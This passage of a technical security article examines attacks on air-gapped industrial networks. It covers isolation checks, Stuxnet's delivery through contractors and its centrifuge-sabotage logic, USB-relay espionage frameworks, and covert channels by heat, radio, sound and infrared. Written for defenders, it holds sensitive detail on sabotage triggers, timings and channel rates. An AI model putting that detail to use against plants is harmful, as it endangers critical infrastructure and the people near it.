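Each of these changes looks harmless to the person making it because they see only one link. At Davis-Besse, the consultant knew about the T1 line and the plant's engineers knew about their link to the corporate network, but the worm's route into the plant required both. A plant's isolation depends on every path into it, including those through other companies' networks.

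AI products have brought a new version of the same problem. Help Net Security reports that 26% of the AI systems already used in operations by companies in the SANS survey can send data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, the organisation using the system was unsure whether it could. The AI supplier, the cloud host and the maker of the control equipment each know their own part, but none of them documents whether the combined system can issue commands.

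Even a plant with good records can still miss a connection. If a plant has McGurk's average of 11 connections and an independent 95% chance of knowing about each, the chance that it knows about all of them is 0.95¹¹, or 57%.

### Checking that a network is isolated

No single test can establish that a connection is absent, so a plant has to combine several that miss different things.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
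|---|---|---|
| Trace every cable and telephone line that crosses the boundary | Fixed links, including forgotten modems | Wireless links; cables that people plug in only now and then |
| Inspect each computer for second network cards and wireless adapters | Machines that sit on two networks | Machines missing from the inventory |
| Listen to the traffic inside the control network | Outside addresses and packets nobody can explain | Links that are silent at the time |
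| Send marked packets from the office and watch for them inside | Working routes inward, even through several networks | Routes that need a password or that only an inside machine can open |
| Unplug the declared link and see whether the office still gets new readings | A second route outward | Routes that carry no readings |
| Scan the company's own internet addresses | Exposed devices | Modems on a supplier's or telephone company's addresses |

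Listening is the safest of the electronic tests, since it adds no traffic to equipment that may react badly to it. It would also have exposed Slammer quickly, because a stream of 376-byte packets is easy to recognise. Test packets are better sent during an outage, when a misbehaving controller can do little harm. The check should start from the cables, because the network diagram may omit connections that the people who drew it didn't know about.

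Few organisations test this thoroughly. Only 21% of the respondents in Christopher's survey ran exercises in which a friendly team imitates an attacker's route into the control network. Tabletop exercises were much more common, named by 68% of those asked how they tested their incident response, but they cannot reveal a forgotten cable.

The result of a check also goes out of date. Suppose undeclared connections appear at random at a rate of λ per year, stay until the next check, and never escape it. With checks T years apart, the average share of the time that the network is really isolated is

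(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If one such connection appears every two years on average (λ = 0.5 per year, an invented figure), a check every three years keeps the network isolated 52% of the time. A yearly check raises this to 79% and a quarterly one to 94%. Real checks miss some connections, so the true shares would be lower. A plant can raise them by making someone sign for every temporary link and remove it on a fixed date, so that it doesn't stay in place until the next check.

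## Natanz: sabotage software carried across an air gap

From about 2007 to 2010, attackers sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz with a program called Stuxnet. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so people carried Stuxnet in, knowingly or not. The program contained every instruction for the sabotage, so it needed no messages from the attackers once it was inside. Most experts think the United States and Israel built it together, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, but neither country has acknowledged this.

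### Two ways to break a rotor

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a tall rotor. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a German control-system specialist who analysed Stuxnet's code, explains that Natanz used the IR-1, an old design that Iran never managed to run reliably. The plant arranged its centrifuges in cascades of 164 machines, each divided into 15 stages. Because rotors kept breaking, Iran added a protection system that closed valves around a vibrating centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. If the pressure in a stage then rose too far, another valve vented the gas.

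Stuxnet had two methods of attack. The earlier version turned the protection system against the centrifuges, and later versions attacked the motors.

| | Version of 2007 | Versions of 2009 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| How it spread | Engineering project files | Project files, USB drives and local networks |
| Controllers it attacked | Siemens S7-417, which ran the protection system | Siemens S7-315, which set the rotors' speed |
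| What it did | Closed valves so that gas flowed in but could not leave | Ran the rotors too fast and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop |
| What operators saw | 21 seconds of normal readings, repeated | Normal speeds |

Analysts disagree about how the later versions hid the changes in speed. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, published by the antivirus company Symantec in February 2011, describes Stuxnet recording earlier speeds and playing them back to the operators' software. Langner says only the pressure attack used a recording. In his account, the speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds in its memory stopped updating and the screens kept showing the last normal values.

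### The contractors

Every copy of Stuxnet contained a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the logs in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) names the five, some with more confidence than others. Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed all worked in industrial automation. The fifth was probably Kala Electric, which Kaspersky describes as the main manufacturer of the IR-1. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) calls Symantec's reconstruction plausible, though the firm could not verify it without the data.

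According to Langner, attackers would begin with such companies because their security was weaker than the plant's and their engineers were allowed to connect laptops and USB drives to the plant's most critical equipment. The engineers would sooner or later carry the software past the guards without knowing it, so the attackers did not have to get in themselves.

It is less clear how Stuxnet reached the companies. It infected a computer at Foolad Technic about 12 hours after the attackers compiled it, which Kaspersky considers too soon for a USB drive to have travelled from the attackers to the company. But the attackers could have sent the file electronically to somebody nearby who put it on a drive, and Symantec warns that the computers' clocks may have been wrong. Symantec thinks someone plugged one infected drive into three computers on the same day at the company that was probably Kala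 Electric.

No log shows the last step, from a contractor into the plant. Kaspersky wasn't certain that Natanz was the target and mentioned Fordow, another Iranian enrichment site, as a possibility. The best evidence for Natanz is in the code for the pressure attack, which is written for groups of 164 devices divided into 15 clusters. This layout matches the cascades Langner reconstructed from pictures of the plant.

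### USB drives and project files

The 2010 versions of Stuxnet exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, so the program ran when a user merely viewed the contents of an infected USB drive. It then hid its files and copied itself to other drives plugged into the computer. After a drive had infected three computers, Stuxnet deleted itself from it, presumably to make discovery less likely.

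The other carrier was a project folder for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to write controllers' programs. Opening an infected project ran Stuxnet. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the earliest known version spread only this way. A plant doesn't need most of the files that visitors bring, but it has to accept project files from any contractors who write its controllers' programs.

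On a local network, Stuxnet also spread through shared folders and flaws in Windows. When two infected computers connected, they compared version numbers, and the newer copy replaced the older one. Infected project files could also deliver updates. The attackers could therefore update Stuxnet throughout an isolated network if a single new copy got in.

The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* describes Natanz's control systems as unconnected to the internet. Outsiders cannot trace the plant's cables to check this, so Natanz could be another case of a network wrongly thought to be isolated. But the attackers evidently believed in the air gap, since they put so much work into crossing it.

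### A program that looked for one plant

On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the component that passes programs between the computer and a controller. It could then add its own code to a controller and leave that code out when an engineer read the program back.

The speed attack began only if the controller was a particular model of S7-315 with a particular communications module. The controller also had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) from either of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, and very few can have been connected to such equipment.

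The code in the controller next checked that the motors were running normally, at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It counted up to 60 suitable readings a minute, starting from 1,187,136, and waited for the total to reach 2,299,104. At the full rate, this took

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 = 18,532.8 minutes ≈ 12.9 days

Two hours later the code set the converters to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. One hertz is 60 revolutions a minute, so this was 84,600 revolutions a minute, about a third faster than the IR-1's normal 63,000. The code then restarted its count from zero, which took about 26.6 days. This time it set the converters to 2 hertz and then back up to 1,064 hertz, over 50 minutes. An IR-1 normally spins faster than certain critical speeds at which its rotor vibrates, and it can break each time it passes through one.

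The two sequences then alternated. In a year of normal operation, an infected controller would have attacked about 14 times, for a total of around seven hours. An engineer who inspected a cascade at a random time would almost certainly have found it running properly.

### No instructions from outside

Stuxnet had a channel to its makers. An infected computer with internet access contacted servers in Malaysia and Denmark, sent them its name and indicated whether it had the Siemens software. The servers could send back new programs for it to run, though Symantec never saw this happen.

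The sabotage didn't depend on this channel. Symantec reasons that the computers used to program the controllers were unlikely to have internet access, so the attackers built all the sabotage functions into Stuxnet itself. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the servers. The attackers could no longer monitor the infected computers or send them new commands, but code already in a controller could keep counting readings and changing speeds.

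Langner adds that the attackers could not have called the attack off even with a working connection. Stuxnet gave an infected workstation no way to disable the code in the controllers. Somebody at the plant would have had to reload each controller from a clean computer. The attackers could only set limits in advance, such as June 24, 2012, the date after which Stuxnet would stop infecting USB drives.

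The implant in the Saudi safety controllers waited for messages over the network, so cutting every route by which an attacker could send them would have left it idle. Stuxnet used the speed of the motors to identify the right plant and determine when to start, so no operator had to choose the moment. Disconnecting a plant already infected with such a program may prevent updates, but it does not stop the sabotage. The staff have to find the program and remove it from the controllers.

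### What the attackers had to know

A program that can't receive instructions must already contain all the information the attack requires. For the speed attack, the attackers needed to know the controllers, the makers of the converters, the normal speeds and the speeds that would harm a rotor. The pressure attack required much more, including the arrangement of the valves, the calibration of the pressure sensors and what operators would expect to see on their screens. Langner thinks the attackers must have tested both methods on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently.

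Symantec estimated that the work could have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported a cost of $1 billion to $2 billion. SecurityWeek reported that security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted that figure. Langner estimates that well over half of the expense went into hiding the attack, and an attacker who didn't mind discovery could save most of that.

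The attackers probably learned about the plant from several sources. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004, and that an Iranian engineer whom the AIVD had recruited got into Natanz and supplied data for Stuxnet's development. Stuxnet also collected information about the Step 7 projects on infected computers. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers may have infected Neda to collect this information, since the logs show no spread beyond that company.

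A related program, Duqu, came to light in 2011. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere (2012) found it nearly identical to Stuxnet but built for espionage, and attributed it to the same people or to someone with access to Stuxnet's source code. They expected it to precede another attack of the same kind. Duqu suggests that people with these skills treated spying as a separate job that came first, though it doesn't show how anyone learned about Natanz.

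Iran made some of the information public. Langner worked out the layout of the cascades from control-room screens shown in official photographs and on Iranian television. Much of this footage dates from 2008 or later, after the pressure attack had been developed, so the attackers must have had a better source.

### Working without feedback

The attackers could learn from Stuxnet's reports which office computers it had reached, but they had no way to find out from an isolated controller whether a rotor had broken. International inspectors published reports on the plant, but Langner points out that the problems visible in those reports in 2009 could have had other causes, because the centrifuges often failed anyway. Unless the attackers still had an informant inside, they couldn't be sure of the cause either.

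This made the pressure attack a gamble. Langner considers it so closely fitted to the plant that a small change in configuration could have made it do nothing, or crash and be discovered. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. Without a live connection that would have let them notice such a change and adjust the code, the attackers had to learn of it some other way and get a new version to the plant.

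Corrections to the software were slow. Symantec lists versions from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. In half of the ten original infections, a new version took about 26 days or more to reach one of the five companies, and it still had to get from there into the plant. Nobody outside the operation knows why the attackers switched from pressure to speed. Langner suggests, among other possibilities, that the pressure attack may have achieved nothing or that somebody may simply have wanted to try something new.

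The air gap also led indirectly to Stuxnet's discovery. Langner infers that by 2009 the attackers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the right computers, or had never had it for the motor controls. They therefore made Stuxnet spread by itself, which made it more likely to be found. A Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, reported it in June 2010.

Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws for Stuxnet's spread beyond Iran. Langner shows that a popular version of this explanation is impossible. An engineer at Natanz could not have caught Stuxnet by connecting his laptop to an infected controller and then released it on the internet, because a controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that infects computers. Langner thinks that contractors carried Stuxnet to their other customers, some of whom shared private networks across continents. The logs support this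 view, since the largest outbreak began at Behpajooh in March 2010 and spread from there to another company, probably Iran's largest steelmaker.

### How many centrifuges Iran lost

Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of two. PCWorld's *First Stuxnet victims were five Iranian industrial automation companies* gives up to 1,000 destroyed centrifuges. Bob's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, in the Jerusalem Post, gives around 2,000. Zetter (2011) describes technicians hauling centrifuges out of the plant one by one, but some of those would have failed without Stuxnet, so the number removed would not equal the number it broke. Langner calls the outcome unclear, partly because no one has published how many controllers were infected.

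Even the higher number would not have stopped the plant. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the nuclear programme by two years, and he doubts that breaking every running centrifuge at once would have delayed it longer. He concludes that the attackers meant to wear the machines out and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. One piece of evidence is that the speed attack left the protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it.

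### The reports of a courier

Journalists have given two accounts of a person who brought Stuxnet into the plant. In the 2019 account by Zetter and Modderkolk, an Iranian engineer posed as a mechanic for a front company. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either put the software into the plant's systems from a USB drive or infected the system of an engineer who worked there. One of Zetter and Modderkolk's sources, quoted in The Times of Israel, called him "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz".

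*De Volkskrant*'s 2024 investigation instead named Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked in Dubai and whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005. According to NL Times, the newspaper thought Stuxnet was likely in a water pump he installed at Natanz, but could not establish whether he knew of his role. SecurityWeek reported Langner's objection that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. An ordinary pump has nowhere to store one. A laptop or USB drive that came with the pump could have carried it, but that is not what the newspaper reported.

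Both accounts rely heavily on intelligence sources whom readers can't check, but they fit the technical evidence for the 2007 version, which could not spread by USB drive on its own. Langner had concluded in 2013 that somebody must have installed it directly or passed on an infected project file. Cyber Daily reports that van Sabben apparently brought an earlier version and that there were probably several phases of infection. A courier may therefore have delivered the first version and unwitting contractors the later ones.

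### Would another barrier have stopped it?

An outward data diode would not have kept Stuxnet out, because it arrived on devices that people connected behind the point where the diode would have been. Langner makes the same argument about firewalls, diodes and air gaps, which he calls good in themselves but insufficient.

A diode would have been worse than the air gap in one respect, because it could have given the attackers the feedback they lacked. The Stuxnet code that was found couldn't have reported through a diode, because it first contacted an ordinary website and sent its report only if the website replied, and the diode would have blocked that reply. But attackers who knew about the diode could have written a version that sent reports without waiting for a reply, if they could also get the reports through the gateway software.

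The same diode could have helped the defenders detect Stuxnet. In Langner's laboratory, an infected computer running Siemens' operator software queried the controllers every five seconds for data that no legitimate program used. A plant could have sent a copy of its network traffic out through a diode to specialists, who would have noticed those queries. This assumes that Natanz used the Siemens operator software, which Langner could not confirm, and that somebody was monitoring the traffic.

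A write-protect switch on the controllers would have delayed the speed attack. Stuxnet automatically tried to infect suitable S7-315 controllers every 15 minutes, and a switch in the protected position would have blocked each attempt. The switch need not have physically broken a circuit, the stricter standard that the Tricon's key failed. Langner found that Stuxnet used the controllers' legitimate features instead of flaws in their firmware, so firmware that rejected new programs would probably have stopped this version. Attackers with this much money might then have looked for a way around the firmware.

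The delay would have lasted until an engineer turned the switch to load a legitimate change. If the controller stayed writable for t minutes, and the infected computer was running and connected throughout, the chance that one of Stuxnet's attempts fell within that time was

P = min(t/15, 1)

A five-minute change would have given the sabotage software a one-in-three chance of getting in, and any change of 15 minutes or more would have let it in. For the S7-417, Symantec found code designed to install itself whenever an operator wrote to the controller. That code was incomplete in the versions Symantec analysed, but a finished version would have got in during the first legitimate change, however brief. As at the Saudi plant, turning the switch back afterwards would not have helped.

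A hardware lock on the frequency converters' maximum frequency might have protected the rotors better. The speed attack raised that maximum, which a plant rarely needs to change. If a jumper inside each converter had fixed it, an infected controller could not have driven the rotors to 84,600 revolutions a minute. The controller could still have slowed them down, since it has to be able to stop the motors.

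A ban on outside media would have stopped the later versions if it had covered contractors' laptops and project files as well as USB drives, and if everyone had obeyed it. An exception for files that passed an antivirus scan would have defeated the ban. Someone submitted the 2007 version to VirusTotal that year, but antivirus companies took six years to recognise it as malicious. The ban would also have done little against a willing courier unless the plant searched people or blocked its computers' ports.

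Such a ban is hard to maintain because new programs still have to get into the controllers. Under one strict method, contractors would have delivered the programs on paper, and the plant's own staff would have typed them into a clean computer. This would have kept Stuxnet out, because it travelled in extra files inside the project folder, not in the text of the program.

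## Espionage tools that relay commands on USB drives

Stuxnet contained all its instructions because its makers could not count on reaching it inside Natanz. Other attackers have stayed in contact with isolated computers by hiding messages on the USB drives that staff carry in and out. This gives them a two-way channel with a delay of days or weeks. The delay hardly matters to someone stealing documents, but it rules out live control of a process that changes within seconds.

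### Seventeen frameworks in 15 years

The Slovak antivirus company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. ESET counted a framework only if it had a hidden, offline way to pass information between an isolated computer and the attacker, either in both directions or only outward. The frameworks spanned 15 years, and four came to light in the first half of 2020.

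All 17 frameworks used USB drives to cross the air gap, attacked only Windows computers and did some form of spying. Most let the attackers work remotely, through an internet-connected computer that used the same USB drives as the isolated one. In the others, someone on site apparently had to prepare the drive and bring back the stolen data. About half the frameworks could only send data outward, so their makers had to decide in advance which files to collect and could not correct the program afterwards.

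The finding about spying follows partly from how ESET chose its cases. A program that entered a plant, broke a machine and sent nothing back would not have met ESET's definition. Stuxnet fits the finding only because it also gathered information, as ESET notes in a remark quoted by SecurityWeek.

### A drive's round trip

In 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. The attackers already controlled an internet-connected computer there, though ESET doesn't know how they got into it. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, malware copied itself onto the drive. The user later took the drive to an isolated computer and, ESET believes, opened what looked like a folder, which installed an implant.

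The implant wrote a description of the isolated computer onto the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the connected computer, malware there sent the description to the attackers' server, which sent back programs for the isolated machine. The implant ran those programs automatically the next time the drive was plugged into the isolated machine. The embassy's own staff carried the drive between the two computers, presumably without knowing that they were relaying data for the attackers.

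ESET inferred part of this sequence, drawing partly on GoldenJackal's later tools. It analysed the program that relays the attackers' software, but never found the one that first infected the drives or the one that copied documents from the isolated computer. The group used a second set of tools against a government organisation in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024. ESET considered it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years.

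*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. One of the group's programs uses removable media to carry commands in and data out, and another spreads the malware to more drives. The tools could also record keystrokes, sound and video. Park names no isolated network that the group entered, so the campaign is stronger evidence that the attackers wanted to reach such networks than that they succeeded.

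IBM's *Hive0154, también conocido como Mustang Panda, lanza la puerta trasera Toneshell actualizada* describes SnakeDisk, a USB worm found in August 2025 and linked to a group aligned with China. It runs only on computers in Thailand, and IBM suggests the worm's makers may be trying to reach isolated government systems. The evidence for this is thin, because SnakeDisk determines the country from a computer's public internet address, which an isolated computer doesn't have. At most, it could prepare drives on a connected machine for use on an isolated one.

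### Three weeks to the first result

If one drive crosses the gap once a week, going in one week and coming out the next, the attacker's first exchange with the isolated computer takes three weeks.

| Week | Drive's direction | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In | An implant on the isolated computer |
| 1 | Out | A description of that computer |
| 2 | In | Delivery of the first command |
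| 3 | Out | The result of the first command |

Each further exchange takes two weeks. If d is the time between crossings, the result of the nth command reaches the attacker at

tₙ = (2n + 1) × d

after the infection. Ten commands, each chosen in the light of the previous result, take 21 weeks. With a live connection, an attacker might finish them in a few minutes. Sending all ten at once would be faster, but the attacker would have to choose the later ones without seeing what the earlier ones did.

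An attacker can shorten d by infecting more drives but not through greater skill, because d depends on how often people carry drives across the air gap. If an infected drive crossed every day, alternately in and out, an exchange would take two days.

The channel can carry a lot of data, and the delay matters little for espionage. A 64-gigabyte drive taken out every two weeks can carry an average of up to 0.42 Mbit per second, enough for a great many documents.

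The same drive would be far too slow for controlling a furnace. It might leave the plant with temperatures recorded minutes earlier, but the attacker's response would not arrive until a week later. By then the furnace's own controller would have adjusted the fuel valve many thousands of times. The attacker could not hold the temperature just below the alarm threshold or react when an operator intervened. An implant could do those things only if its makers had built the rules into it, as Stuxnet's makers did.

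A slow channel could still help an attacker prepare sabotage. If a USB drive had carried reports back, Stuxnet's makers could have learned within weeks that an attack had failed and sent in a corrected version. The delay prevents an attacker from steering the process, but not from improving a program that runs by itself.

A wired route removes the delay. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* summarises a June 2026 report by the security company Sygnia on Velvet Ant, a Chinese spying group. The group reached a network with no internet access through a chain of compromised internal servers, and the oldest traces date from 2016. It could run a program inside the network by sending an ordinary web request to a public server. Such a chain cannot cross a real air gap, although the article calls the network air-gapped. The case resembles Davis-Besse, where people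 relied on isolation that did not exist.

### Tools that nobody has found

ESET could compare only the frameworks that somebody had discovered, and discovery is slow. SecurityWeek reports that one of them, USBStealer, dates to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. ESET also points out that isolated computers send antivirus companies no reports of new malware. ESET has never had samples of three of the 17 frameworks, which are known only from leaked documents and would probably have been missing from the list without the leak.

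Researchers may only partly understand a tool even after it is discovered. Ramsay, which ESET found in 2020, gathered documents in a hidden folder for later collection. According to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, one part added copies of the malware to programs on removable drives, and this is only "believed to be" how it crossed air gaps.

Even apart from ESET's definition, the published cases probably over-represent spying relative to sabotage. A spying tool has to keep writing to drives and sending data from a connected computer, and someone could notice any of these transfers. A sabotage program may act once and look like an equipment fault. The published cases therefore support the claim that attackers often use USB drives to steal from isolated networks, but they provide very little evidence of how often anyone has tried to damage a plant this way, since Stuxnet is almost the only example.

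The same caution applies to the finding that every framework used USB drives. Investigators know to check USB drives, so they might have missed a tool that relied on something else. The delay calculation doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on how the drive moves, not on which tools people have found.

### Scanning stations

A scanning station is a computer at the boundary that checks each drive for malware before anyone takes it in. It works best against malware that antivirus companies already know, such as Retadup, a USB worm used by criminals. In 2019 French police took over the worm's servers and used them to remove it from more than 850,000 devices, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026). Copies could survive on old drives and on computers without internet access. In 2024 someone registered the worm's old server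 addresses again, and Kaspersky's products blocked about 15,000 of its attacks between January and September 2026. A station with current antivirus software should detect the worm on an old drive.

Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) relays a Nikkei report based on internal army documents. The army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief in March 2024, and six of them carried malware previously linked to a Chinese hacker group. More than 50 computers had contact with the infected drives, and nearly half of those computers handled classified data. The army's rules required scans on receipt and during use, but nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier complained that a computer was slow.

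This could mean that the scans missed the malware or that nobody ran them properly. *Вирус из Китая проник в закрытую систему японской армии через обычный USB-накопитель* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the army broke its own security rules, which makes the second explanation plausible. A plant can guard against improper scanning by making the isolated computer's port accept only drives that the scanning station has just approved.

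Even a well-run scan can miss new malware, so a scanning station could also check for unexpected changes. If it copied each drive's contents before the drive entered the isolated network and compared them when the drive came out, it should detect the hidden files that GoldenJackal's implant wrote, even if no antivirus company had seen the implant. The comparison would come too late to prevent the infection, but it could stop the implant's first report from reaching the attackers.

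### Rebuilt files and dedicated drives

File-rebuilding software opens a document, extracts the text and pictures, and writes them into a new file. This leaves behind any hidden code, even if nobody has recognised it as malware. The method suits manuals and reports but is little use for software updates or controller programs, because the plant needs the code they contain.

Some organisations keep dedicated drives for their isolated networks, but this works only if people follow the rule. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* quotes part of an interview in which a man named Henkel recalls pilots using the same drives on classified and unclassified systems. He says staff in Afghanistan bought drives in local markets, and enemies of the United States began supplying infected ones to the vendors. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how a shortage of approved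 drives can lead people to break the rule.

Drives with built-in encryption can spread malware too. In a 2023 statement carried by Head Topics' *Kaspersky uncovers APT campaign targeting APAC government entities*, Kaspersky described spies who exploited one type of encrypted drive used by governments in Asia and the Pacific, with malware that copied itself from one such drive to another. Encryption protects a drive if it is lost, but once the user unlocks it to work with it, malware on the computer can use it too.

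A stricter rule would let drives go in but never come out. The attacker would then receive no description of the isolated computer and no results from commands run on it. Write-once discs have a similar effect, because an implant can't add a reply to a finished disc. Henkel's pilots had used CDs before they changed to USB drives. Neither measure would stop a self-contained program like Stuxnet.

### Blocked ports and one-way import links

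A plant can disable its computers' USB ports in software, remove them or fill them with resin. An implant with full control of a computer may be able to undo the software setting, but it can't reopen a port that has been filled or removed. Engineers still have to load new programs, so at least one machine usually keeps a working port or accepts a laptop by cable. Blocking also has to cover devices other than drives, because a device that looks like a USB drive can identify itself as a keyboard and type commands.

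The connected computer needs protection as well, because the attackers' messages pass through it. In Help Net Security's *How to protect air-gapped networks from malicious frameworks*, ESET first recommends preventing email access on such computers. Prompt updates help on both sides of the gap. Over 75% of the frameworks ESET compared used malicious shortcuts or files that start automatically from a drive, and Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the decade before the comparison.

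A one-way import link replaces the USB drive with a data diode that lets data into the control network but not out. Every file passes one checkpoint, where the plant can scan and log it, and no drive carries a reply back. The link also removes the delay of carrying a drive by hand, so an attacker who controls the sending computer could deliver commands within seconds. If the plant also has an outward diode, the results might come back just as fast. A plant can restore some of the delay by having a person approve each transfer.

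None of these measures reliably stops a valid file with harmful contents. Suppose an attacker compromises a contractor's computer and changes the new program for a furnace's safety controller so that it cuts off the fuel at 480 °C instead of 430 °C. The file contains no malware for a scanner to find. It can arrive on a dedicated drive, through the one permitted port or over the import link. If staff instead type in the limit from a document, rebuilding the document preserves the wrong number. A digital signature would show only that the file came from the contractor. To catch the change, someone at the plant has to compare the new limit with an approved value that did not come from the contractor's computer, or test the program on a spare controller before loading it.

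## Laboratory signals across air gaps by heat, light, sound and radio

A malicious program on an isolated computer can send signals without a network or a USB drive by warming the air, flashing a light, playing a sound too high for people to hear, or making the computer's wiring give off radio waves. Researchers have built such covert channels in laboratories for more than 25 years, and many of the best-known examples come from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. A data diode doesn't block these signals, because they don't pass through its fibre.

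The experiments assume that an implant is already on the isolated computer, perhaps carried in by someone, as at Natanz. The implant distinguishes a covert channel from a side channel, which *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) defines as a leak from a device that nobody has compromised. Most of the experiments show how an implant could send data out. Fewer deal with incoming commands, which are a greater danger to a safety system.

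### Heat between two desktop computers

*BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) tested ordinary desktop computers placed side by side, as they often are when one person needs one for the internet and another for an isolated network. The sending computer runs heavy calculations to heat itself. The receiving computer detects the heat through the temperature sensor on its motherboard.

With the two cases almost touching, the receiver's temperature rose by one degree Celsius after three minutes and by four degrees after 26. Every extra centimetre added about 0.35 minutes, so at a distance of d centimetres the first degree took roughly

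t = 3 + 0.35 × d minutes

or about 15 minutes at 35 centimetres. Beyond 40 centimetres the receiver detected nothing. The computers also have to cool down between signals, which limits the channel to between one and eight bits an hour. Either computer can send, though not both at once. In one demonstration, a computer used heat to order its neighbour to fire a toy rocket launcher.

### Leaks by radio and sound

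Data moving between a computer's processor and its memory creates rapidly changing currents, which give off weak radio waves. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) describes an attack that uses these waves to send data. In the simplest version, an implant writes to memory continuously to send a 1 and pauses to send a 0. An attacker nearby picks up the signal with an antenna and a radio receiver. At 1,000 bits per second the signal reached three metres with 2% to 4% of bits wrong, and at 100 bits per second it reached seven metres without errors. At the faster rate, the implant could send a 4,096-bit encryption key in about four seconds.

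Someone who works at the computer can also unknowingly carry in the receiver. Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, used an infected smartwatch to pick up tones from a computer's speaker, 18.5 kilohertz for a 0 and 19.5 kilohertz for a 1. The watch can later forward the data over Wi-Fi. Each tone in the test lasted 50 milliseconds, which gives 20 bits per second before error checking. The wearer's body and wrist movement weaken the signal.

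Neither method can change what a safety controller does, but either could give a saboteur the feedback that Stuxnet's makers lacked. A single bit is enough to report that a machine has stopped.

### Commands by infrared light

Security cameras can see infrared light, which people can't. In *aIR-Jumper*, Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici (2017) used infrared light to send data into a building. An attacker in the street flashes infrared lamps at a camera, and an implant with access to the camera's video reads the flashes. The camera records 30 frames per second and needs at least two frames to register a signal, so each lamp can send 15 bits per second and eight lamps can send 120.

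The implant can reply by changing the brightness of the camera's own night-vision lights. The test camera took about 50 milliseconds to change brightness, so with n levels of brightness the maximum rate was

R = 20 × log₂ n bits per second

which gives 20 bits per second with two levels and 40 with four. Guri and colleagues calculated a range of about 160 metres for these outgoing signals. They put the incoming range at up to kilometres, but they took this from other people's work on lights and cameras and did not measure it.

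This channel is fast enough for an attacker to steer a slow process while it runs, which isn't possible with a USB drive carried in once a week. Leaving aside error checks, the implant would take 0.8 seconds to send out a 16-bit temperature reading and 0.13 seconds to receive a 16-bit command. It would have to reach both the cameras and the furnace's controllers, so keeping them on separate networks prevents the attack. Nuclear plants have a particular reason to check that these networks are separate, because the NRC's draft guide puts security and safety functions together at Level 4.

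### Commands by radio to a device without a radio

Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, sent data to small circuit boards that had no camera, microphone or radio. The copper tracks on a board act as crude antennas, and components at the chip's pins turn the incoming radio wave into a slight change in voltage. The chip's analogue-to-digital converter, which turns voltages into numbers, can measure that change. The attacker switches a transmitter on for a 1 and off for a 0. Software on the chip averages the readings for each bit and compares the result with a threshold that adjusts for slow drift in the readings.

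All 14 boards the researchers tested picked up radio signals this way. Eight were cryptocurrency wallets, and none was an industrial controller. The researchers tested one development board at a distance, using a 20-watt transmitter to send 1,000 bits per second. The board received every bit correctly at three metres and got 781 of 12,565 bits wrong at 20 metres. The signal also got through a concrete wall when the board was five metres away.

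They also claim rates of up to 100,000 bits per second, based on a pattern of alternating ones and zeros that was still visible in the readings at that speed. They did not decode a message at that rate over a distance.

The power that reaches a board falls with the square of the distance, so the range grows with the square root of the transmitter's power P. With the same antenna and a clear path,

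d ≈ 20 × √(P/20) metres

for P in watts. A range of 200 metres would therefore take about 2,000 watts, and walls would raise this further. An attacker can buy a stronger transmitter or a more directional antenna, so greater resources do extend the range.

| Experiment | Signal | Direction | Distance | Rate | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper | Heat | Both | Up to 40 cm | 1–8 bits per hour | Implants on both computers |
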